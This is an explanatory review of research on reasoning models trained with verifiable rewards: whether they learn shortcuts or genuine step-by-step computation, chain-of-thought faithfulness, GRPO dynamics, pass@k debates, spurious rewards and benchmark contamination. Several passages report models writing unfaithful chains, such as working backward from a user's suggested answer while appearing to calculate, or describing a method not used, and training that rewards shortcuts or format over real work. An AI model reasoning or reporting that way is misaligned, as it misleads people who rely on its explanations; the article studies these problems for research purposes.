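# Shortcuts and step-by-step computation in reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards

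## The two kinds of solution and how they differ

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. The input goes through a fixed number of layers in order, so a single pass can perform at most a fixed number of operations that build on one another, however hard the question is. The model can get around this limit by writing out partial results, because each token it produces becomes part of the input to later passes.

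A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between receiving a problem and giving its final answer. It began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Models did better on simple logic and arithmetic when the prompt contained worked examples or told them to think step by step. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long chain without being asked, because their developers trained them to.

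Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop using DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. The model gets a problem and writes several attempts, each a chain followed by an answer. A verifier, which is a program or another model, checks each answer and assigns the reward. The network's parameters are then updated to make the attempts with correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Typically nothing in the loop checks the chain, so an attempt with an absurd step still earns full reward if its answer is correct.

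How the model reached its last line is therefore an open question. A good model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. This would be step-by-step computation, which reaches the answer through intermediate results that depend on one another, whether the model writes them down or holds them in its activations (the numbers its units take on during a pass). Or the model might have seen the sentence in training, or simply associate the two cities. Either would be a shortcut, a way to get credit for an answer without doing the work the problem is meant to test. A shortcut fails once someone removes the surface feature, memorised item or flaw in the check that it depends on.

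In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, an audit of solutions to hard science problems, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) hold that whether a technique is a shortcut depends on its role in the solution. Trying out candidate roots is legitimate if the trials cover every possibility, but recalling one candidate and checking it against a single condition is not. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a more mechanical criterion, under which an answer counts as shortcut reasoning if it passes only while a hint or a verifier loophole is present. This criterion is easier to apply if one already knows which hint or loophole to remove.

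The two kinds can also occur together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found internal features (patterns of activation that stand for a concept) for Texas, and when they suppressed these and switched on the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the intermediate state. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route in the same forward pass. Their tracing method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that such a mixture exists but is little evidence of how common it is.

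### Two questions and four combinations

Arguments about whether models "really" reason often conflate two questions. The first is whether the method is general, so that it would still work if the names, numbers or wording changed. The second is whether the model does its computation in the written chain, so that changing what the chain says would change the answer. A step is load-bearing if changing it would change the answer, and decorative if altering or deleting it would have almost no effect.

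*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's answer depends on its chain from whether its method is robust. Its experiments measure the first, and a model that bypasses its chain may still compute the answer robustly inside the network. Whether a chain is decorative or load-bearing is therefore not evidence of how good the method is. All four combinations are possible, and there is a small example of each.

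The case most people imagine is a general method written out in a load-bearing chain of thought, meaning one that the answer depends on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The chain squares the legs, adds the squares to get 169, takes the root, 13, and sums the sides to get 30. If the chain is load-bearing, changing the 13 to 14 should change the answer to 31. If the method is general, it should give 40 for legs of 8 and 15. A model may well have the answer for such a familiar triangle before it writes anything, so the example works better as an illustration than as a test. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that the chain has to matter for what it calls maximally serial tasks, roughly those whose steps must come one after another. It defines the load-bearing gap as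 the accuracy a model loses when a simple procedure replaces its chain. If the replacement ignores the original chain's content, accuracy falls to the maximum achievable in a fixed number of passes, however the model was trained.

A model can also use a sound method without writing out the steps. Asked which month comes six months after August, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February, all in one forward pass. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the network represents a number by its position on several circles, one for the remainder after division by 2, one for 5, one for 10 and so on, and adds on each circle separately. The underlying paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), found the same mechanism at work on hours, days and months, as one would hope of a general method. When the researchers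 changed the positions on the circles to represent a different sum, the month in the answer changed too, although the intervention had to be many times stronger than the natural signal. A model with this circuit could also write out "September, October, November..." before answering, but it might not use the list to compute the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the result while another looked up that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it had not used. Barez and colleagues classify the lookup under "latent shortcuts". That seems too harsh, at least in the sense of shortcut that matters here, because the lookup still works when the surface form of the problem changes. The same feature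 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations that required adding a 6 and a 9.

The reverse case is a poor heuristic that the model spells out and then follows. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as arbitrary code numbers, stated a different rule: find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This produced the correct grid, but it might well have failed if the colours had been numbered differently. About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule,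 compared with about 7% for humans, though the team could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules.

In over 90% of the cases the team examined, the output grid followed the stated rule, whether or not the rule was correct. This suggests that the models used the rules to produce the grids. However, they gave the rule as part of the answer, not in the chain of thought, and agreement between a rule and a grid is weaker evidence than editing the rule and seeing the grid change.

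The last combination, and the one that worries people most, is a shortcut beneath a chain that only looks like step-by-step computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and mentioned that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had no apparent way to compute that cosine internally, but it wrote 0.8. A trace of the network's computation showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. When the suggestion was changed, the chain ended at the new number. The written chain appears to calculate the answer, but the model had worked backward from the suggested answer to get the intermediate step. When given an easy square root and a misleading hint, the same model computed the root correctly and kept its answer.

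### What a correct answer and a plausible chain leave open

A correct answer settles neither question, since any of these combinations can produce one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) adds that the same problem can require different methods from different models. A model trained on three school arithmetic problems may have to work out the fourth, while one trained on ten thousand can probably complete the next by familiarity, or simply recall the answer if that very problem was in its training data.

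Human examiners also have trouble telling whether someone reasoned out an answer or memorized it. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested a candidate's reasoning when it was new, but a correct answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied question banks.

A plausible chain is better evidence than a bare answer, but it can mislead in more than one way. Barez and colleagues count a chain as a faithful explanation only if its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning given, the chain leaves out no critical cause, and the steps are sound. They describe a model that wrongly gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13", and gets the perimeter right. Following the written steps would have given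 the wrong perimeter, so the model corrected the error without writing down the correction.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (the chain reflects what the model relied on) from validity (the steps are correct). A chain can easily have one without the other. The colour-sorting rule may be a faithful record of a bad idea, while the school method for 36 + 59 is a valid procedure that the network did not use. Reading the chain can at best establish validity. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as cutting or altering steps. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that if this changes the answer, the chain contributes to it, but the model may still be doing other computation that it never writes down.

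The strongest evidence against trusting a tidy chain comes from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which trained small models to find paths through mazes, using the record of a standard search algorithm as the chain. A program can check such a record line by line, which isn't possible for R1's long, free-form chains. The validity of a model's record was only loosely correlated with the correctness of its path. The group then trained models on records swapped in from other mazes, and these models did as well or better. Further reinforcement learning raised their accuracy, while their records stayed almost entirely invalid. These models are narrow, and a model trained on irrelevant chains may use them quite differently from how a large model trained on human prose uses its own. Still, the results show that a chain can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean.

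### Retrieval, reasoning and the argument between them

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search, through intermediate concepts, for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer. This definition would at least make the dispute more precise. Formally, the system passes through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and halts at the first state sₖ that satisfies the stopping condition H(x, sₖ) = 1. The choice of the next step and the moment of stopping must both depend on the results of earlier steps, so having many steps is not enough to count as reasoning.

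This requires more than step-by-step computation. Llama's addition with months would not qualify, because it follows the same steps (convert, add, convert back) every time. Nwadike and colleagues grant that reasoning can be internal, but they hold that a single forward pass cannot in general carry out a search of open-ended length. They prefer to evaluate written chains because outsiders can inspect them. This approach is sensible for hard problems, where nobody knows in advance how many steps are needed, but it is less helpful for short ones.

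Others doubt the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) considers the possibility that pattern matching is "neither shallow nor a fallback mechanism" but how neural networks, including human brains, solve problems. If so, the content of a problem, and not only its form, should influence people's answers too. Generality would then come in degrees, and some sensitivity to surface detail would not count against machines in particular.

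*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, presents the public version of the argument. Kambhampati does not deny that reasoning models work, but he argues that they perform "approximate retrieval", in which they rebuild likely text from an enormous store of examples. He places this process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The idea dates from the time of GPT-4, which solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems. Kambhampati reports that its accuracy plummeted when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that causes no difficulty for ordinary planning software. Applied to reasoning models, the hypothesis is that the chain works like someone mumbling to jog their memory. For a given task, adding some extra text to the prompt may raise the probability of a correct solution, and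 training teaches the model to produce such text, which need not make sense to a reader.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, one of the researchers behind the grid puzzles, writes in the same essay that the chains improve results. But she adds that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't even useful, since one can remove it. She would like models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them where nobody can check the result, though she says how much this matters depends on the use.

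Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on puzzles "wrong". He attributes its results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He can also point to an OpenAI reasoning model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. The critics Quanta Magazine interviewed concede that findings about smaller, open models may not apply to the newest ones.

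Bubeck's reply is strong on the first question but weak on the second. Nobody can look up the answer to an open problem, so a model that solves one has something more general than a memory of solutions, and "approximate retrieval" must be broadened to include combining known pieces into new proofs. In 2024 the hypothesis made a sharp prediction, that performance would collapse if the names were disguised, but it is harder to say what result would count against the present version. However, solving a new problem does not show that the written chain carried the computation. Bubeck says anyone can look at the chain for the unit distance proof, but OpenAI released only a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. The company has withheld the raw chains of its commercial reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Outsiders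 could investigate the second question by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes, but they can mostly do this only on the models Bubeck considers out of date.

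## What a reward for correct answers strengthens

RLVR rewards final answers, so whether it teaches step-by-step computation or shortcuts depends on how often each gets past the verifier. Most of the open research uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. The attempts at one problem form a group, and each gets a reward R of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

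A = (R − μ) / σ

The result, A, is called the attempt's advantage. The update makes every token of the attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to the size of A.

Suppose a model writes eight attempts at one problem. Two derive the correct answer, two guess it, and four give wrong answers. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training therefore reinforces the two guesses as strongly as the two derivations.

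How this affects the habit of guessing depends on the four failures. If all four were guesses, guessing gets +2 and −4 while derivation gets +2, so the update favours derivation. If all four were derivations with arithmetic slips, the update favours guessing. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the general rule. Suppose n of the G attempts succeed, and some feature, such as a particular kind of step, appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures. GRPO strengthens the feature when k⁺/n is greater than k⁻/(G − n), meaning that it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

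### Why reliability can favour derivation

A lucky guess on one problem will often be an unlucky guess on the next. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let α be the probability that an attempt with a correct chain of thought ends in the correct answer, and β the same probability for an attempt with a flawed chain. Their "Logic Prior" assumption is that α > β. If p is the share of attempts with correct chains, the mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β, and in a large group the average advantages are

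- (1 − p)(α − β) / σ for correct chains
- −p(α − β) / σ for flawed chains

The first is positive and the second negative, so on average the update makes correct chains more likely. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and p = 0.25, the average advantage is about +1.08 for a correct chain and −0.36 for a flawed one. Flawed chains that reach the right answer by luck still get a positive advantage, but those that reach a wrong answer outweigh them.

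However, the algebra uses no property of logic, so it holds for any division of attempts into two classes and predicts that training will strengthen whichever class the verifier rewards more often. If a shortcut works on 95% of the training problems and careful derivation works on 80%, because long calculations sometimes go wrong, then α < β and the theorem predicts that training will strengthen the shortcut. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a base model (the model before RLVR) has picked up biases or false beliefs that still lead to correct answers. They suspect that this explains the mixed languages and poor readability of R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without first showing it worked examples. They also note that the theorem's guarantee covers only the training problems.

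To test this in practice, they reran DAPO, an open training recipe based on GRPO, on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. A smaller reasoning model judged each chain three times. Among attempts with correct answers, the share with correct chains rose from the first steps of training, as the theorem predicts. But after 400 steps, when the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, the median share of correct chains for those questions was only about 0.7. With hardly any wrong answers left to compare with, a reward for answers could do little about the remaining flawed chains.

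Wen and colleagues also propose a stricter way to score models. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Given G samples of which C are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (G − C choose k) / (G choose k)

CoT-Pass@K replaces C, the number of samples with a correct answer, with the number in which both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. One 2024 problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. Pass@k counts this sample as a success, but CoT-Pass@K doesn't because the reasoning is wrong.

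On plain pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as k grew and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The gap was small on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

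The main weakness of this evidence is the judge. Wen and colleagues confirmed many of its verdicts by hand, but they point out that the trained model may partly have learned to write chains in which this judge can't find errors. A second test avoids this problem. They trained fresh copies of the base model on chains from different stages of RLVR, and copies trained on chains from later stages did better on new problems. A copy trained on the finished model's chains was almost as accurate as the finished model. Even chains that the judge had marked as flawed became better training data as RLVR went on. The chains therefore improved in some way, but neither test shows that the model's answer depended on what its chain said.

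### When the shortcut is good enough

Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics is hard to check. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) therefore uses two tasks in which a program can check the solution as well as the answer. In activity scheduling, the model sees a table of activities with start and end times and must pick as many as possible without overlaps. The standard method is to sort the activities by end time and take each one that doesn't overlap those already chosen. In the longest increasing subsequence task, the model sees a column of numbers and must find the longest rising sequence that keeps the original order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 3, the length of the sequence in rows 3, 4 and 5.

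The model had to give both the rows it chose and how many there were. The count is a small number and easy to guess, while the list of rows is much harder to get right by luck. Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 problems per task, with 5 to 16 rows each, and kept only problems with a single best solution. They tested on lengths that did not occur in training. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they trained it with GRPO under five different rewards:

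- **Answer only:** 1 if the count is correct.
- **Answer and format:** 90% of the reward for the count, and 10% for writing out some reasoning and using the required layout (subsequence task only).
- **Exact rows:** 1 if the list of rows is exactly right.
- **Prefix:** partial credit for the part of the list that is right from the beginning, with a small penalty for a list of the wrong length.
- **Sorting:** 1 if the sorted list that the model writes before scheduling is right (scheduling only).

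In scheduling, the answer-only reward improved both the count and the list of rows, even though it ignored the rows. Alam and Rastogi took 256 samples per problem and looked at the most common response. The count in that response was correct on about 24% of problems before training and 68% after. The list of rows was correct on 0.4% before and 34% after. Rewarding the rows directly raised this to about 72%.

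On the subsequence task, by contrast, the model stopped writing a chain of thought after a few updates with the answer-only reward and gave only its answer. The most common count was correct more often than before training, but the lists of rows remained poor, even compared with the base model's. Getting the count right without being able to say which rows were counted is a fairly strong sign of a shortcut, though dropping the chain of thought isn't in itself a sign of one.

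Rewarding the format kept the responses long but hardly changed the accuracy. Nearly all of these responses contained Python code, compared with 35% for the base model, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. The format reward seems to have produced text that did not help the model solve the problem. The two rewards based on rows raised the accuracy of the most common list from about 8% to 40% or slightly more.

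Alam and Rastogi then tried to find out what the model was doing instead. They trained a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, to guess the model's count from simple properties of the numbers, such as how often the next number is larger and what a crude greedy search would find. The properties explained none of the variation in the base model's answers, but 74% after answer-only training and 87% after training with the format reward. They take this as a sign that RLVR had strengthened heuristics, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the properties approximate the true answer well, so a model that solved every problem properly would also be predictable from them. The models trained on exact rows and prefixes, which found the right rows far more often, were about as predictable (78% and 84%).

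Even in scheduling, the written steps did not match how the models reached their answers. The models often began with a list they said was sorted by end time, which is the right first step. After training on the rows, this list was exactly right only about 2% of the time, although the final schedule was usually right. A partly wrong order can still lead to the correct schedule, because the order of the rejected activities often doesn't matter. On average, the longest correctly ordered stretch covered about half the list. Still, a model that worked from these lists would probably make many more mistakes. Alam and Rastogi did not test this directly by editing the lists to see whether the schedule changed.

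Rewarding the sorting, the obvious remedy, backfired. The model trained on the sorting reward alone wrote out the sorted list as its answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Adding the sorting reward to the others did no better than rewarding the rows. The model recovered when the researchers switched from the sorting reward to the answer reward after 10 updates, but when they switched after 30, it could no longer improve even on the training problems.

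These results come from two small puzzles and one main model. Alam and Rastogi found similar trends in Llama 3.1 8B, which is a useful check because Qwen models can improve even under spurious rewards. The difference between the tasks fits Wen and colleagues' theorem fairly well. A 7-billion-parameter model probably gets about as much reward for estimating the length of a rising sequence from its general look as for trying to work it out, so training would have done little to favor the real method.

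### The pass@k dispute

A separate question is whether RLVR teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

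A small example shows how both can happen. Say a base model solves problem X in 30% of attempts and problem Y in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16% and its pass@128 is about 96%. Training raises X to 90% and lowers Y to 0.1%, so pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to about 56%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossover as a polarisation in which some problems become near-certain successes and others near-certain failures. Rare successes can easily disappear under GRPO. With eight attempts at a 2% chance each, 85% of the groups for Y contain no correct answer. Those groups give the model no signal, while updates from other problems keep changing its parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the loss to small samples, because a group of attempts at a borderline problem can commit the model to the wrong kind of solution.

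Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. The base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the solutions it was itself most likely to write, though they checked this on only two problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning chains, raised pass@k at every k.

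The first objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the chains for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. This shows that base models can find real solutions to hard problems, but the AIME sample is too small to establish how much of the crossover comes from guessing.

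Guessing can't fully explain the crossover, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The result in programming seems to depend on the training recipe. Wen and colleagues tested two other programming models that had gone through RLVR after distillation. Both stayed ahead of their starting model up to k = 1,024. In mathematics, a model of the same kind showed no clear advantage at large k, even on CoT-Pass@K.

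Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by The Decoder, was not surprised by the crossover but thought the two mathematics datasets used for training were too narrow to reveal the limits of reinforcement learning. Yue agreed that the study had focused on models that, unlike OpenAI's, were trained without first being fine-tuned on chains of thought. Others report that longer training on more varied problems does extend what a model can solve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) lists this position among the main replies.

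*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary RLVR made a fair number of them solvable, but as training continued, the model stopped being able to solve more and more of the other problems it could solve before. A study that measures only the total number of solvable problems could easily miss the gains.

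Even so, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so there is no sharp line between a new solution and an extremely rare one. Whether training creates new solutions is also a separate question from whether it strengthens shortcuts. Making a rare but sound derivation reliable would be a real improvement in how a model solves problems, even if the derivation wasn't new.

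### Learning to combine skills

To control what a model knew beforehand, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught it a set of made-up functions that transform strings of letters. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. A memorised table of two-function results would not help with longer chains, so the model had probably learned a general way of passing results from one step to the next.

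The training problems had to require combining skills, though. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded a model only on single functions, it got better at those but still failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where models trained on two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training using operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on them and worked about as well for single operations as training on those alone. The gap was widest when the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. On longer problems of this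 kind, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations fell to almost zero, even though it could do each operation nearly perfectly.

The same approach helps with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems joined together, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78% instead of 58%. The way the parts are combined also affects learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The skills models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to larger sets of numbers and new shapes of expression, but models learned shallow, balanced expressions first and continued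 to struggle with some lopsided ones.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a less favourable result in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on arithmetic with disguised numbers, showing each how to work forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. Reinforcement learning taught the model that had seen both methods to choose the right one for each problem, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had seen only the backward method stayed at about 12% on problems suited to the forward one. On chains of several problems, reinforcement learning helped only if the fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.

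Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that this is in tension with the string experiments. One possible reason is that their training chains had three to five parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that simple combinations were enough to start the learning. A model that never solves a five-part problem never receives a reward for it. If so, the difference between the results has more to do with how much a model must be able to do before reinforcement learning starts than with what reinforcement learning can build.

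The experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues supports this view and is also relevant to shortcuts. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, then rewarded it for reducing a string to a target symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit, so the model had to compress several steps into one. It could do this validly, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a" when the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". It could also write an invalid step, since the reward did not depend on whether the steps were valid.

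During GRPO training, the model produced more and more valid compressed steps, and invalid ones stayed rare. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems within 16. This worked only if earlier training had included sequences of consecutive reductions; the same number of isolated reductions was not enough. Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect when simplifying logic circuits. After training, it also used a simplification that nobody had demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

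Another copy of the small model, trained for comparison only on its own successful attempts, learned many invalid steps because it imitated everything in those attempts, including the mistakes. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it makes a bad step less likely if the step appears more often in failures than in successes. The string task probably makes this easier, since an invalid rewrite seldom leads to the target symbol. But a rough estimate of how long a rising sequence is will often be right, so failures provide much less evidence against estimating.

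## Memorised answers brought out by reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues' theorem implies that random rewards should have no consistent effect on accuracy, because correct and flawed reasoning chains would receive them equally often.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that it can have a large one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. After 300 steps, its accuracy had risen by between 14 and 29 percentage points, depending on what earned a reward of 1:

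- **The correct answer:** 29.1 points
- **The majority answer**, the model's own most common answer in 64 attempts before training: 27.1 points
- **A wrong answer**, using only problems where the majority answer was incorrect: 24.1 points
- **A coin toss:** 21.4 points
- **The format**, meaning any answer inside a box: 13.8 points

Rewards given for format, for wrong answers or at random rarely helped Meta's Llama models or OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and often made them worse. Even for Qwen, the effect depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, rewards for correct answers helped clearly more than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

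### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues think that training draws out habits the model already had. Their main example is "code reasoning", in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program in its chain of thought and then writes down what the program would print, although it cannot run code. Before training, the model often did this, in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Under every spurious reward, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% or more, and problems where the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58% of the average gain.

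They also tested whether the code caused the improvement. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to responses without code, the reward stopped helping Qwen. But the wrong-answer reward helped as much on MATH-500 with this restriction as without it, so code can't be the whole explanation.

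It is less clear how random rewards could favour any habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, while a token at 0.01 hits it at 0.012. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and the model may come to favour what it already does most often. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

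Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the clipping correction. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the random reward did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues' paper, and found that most reported starting accuracies well below the official figures. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly evaluated. If these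 findings hold, much of the training may have taught the model to answer in the form the test expects. Shao and colleagues write in the February 2026 revision of their paper that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Completing half a problem

Format can't explain why the model could solve so many of these problems in the first place. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, suspected contamination, meaning that the training data contained benchmark problems or answers. They tested for it by showing models only the beginning of a problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced word for word the rest of a MATH-500 question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then wrote a chain of thought and gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same opening, Llama 3.1 8B made up a different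 question.

Wu and colleagues measured how often a model restores the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contains the correct answer. With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt, the rates of exact completion were:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
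| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Given the same partial prompts, Qwen answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly and Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

This is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained the text of many MATH-500 problems. Models can guess some endings, but not many. When shown 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, both models completed only 5% of them. The answer rate is weaker evidence, because once Qwen has restored the missing words, it has the whole problem and may simply solve it. Wu and colleagues suspect that the solutions leaked too, because the continuations often contained coherent reasoning and valid Python. However, Shao and colleagues observed that the model stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems are changed, which would be unlikely if it only recalled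 the answers.

To see what spurious rewards do without leakage, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, and separately on 700 with ten. The answers are often long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct-answer reward gave partial credit for coming close. If a is the model's answer, b the true one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

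r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains on the five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared at ten steps. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

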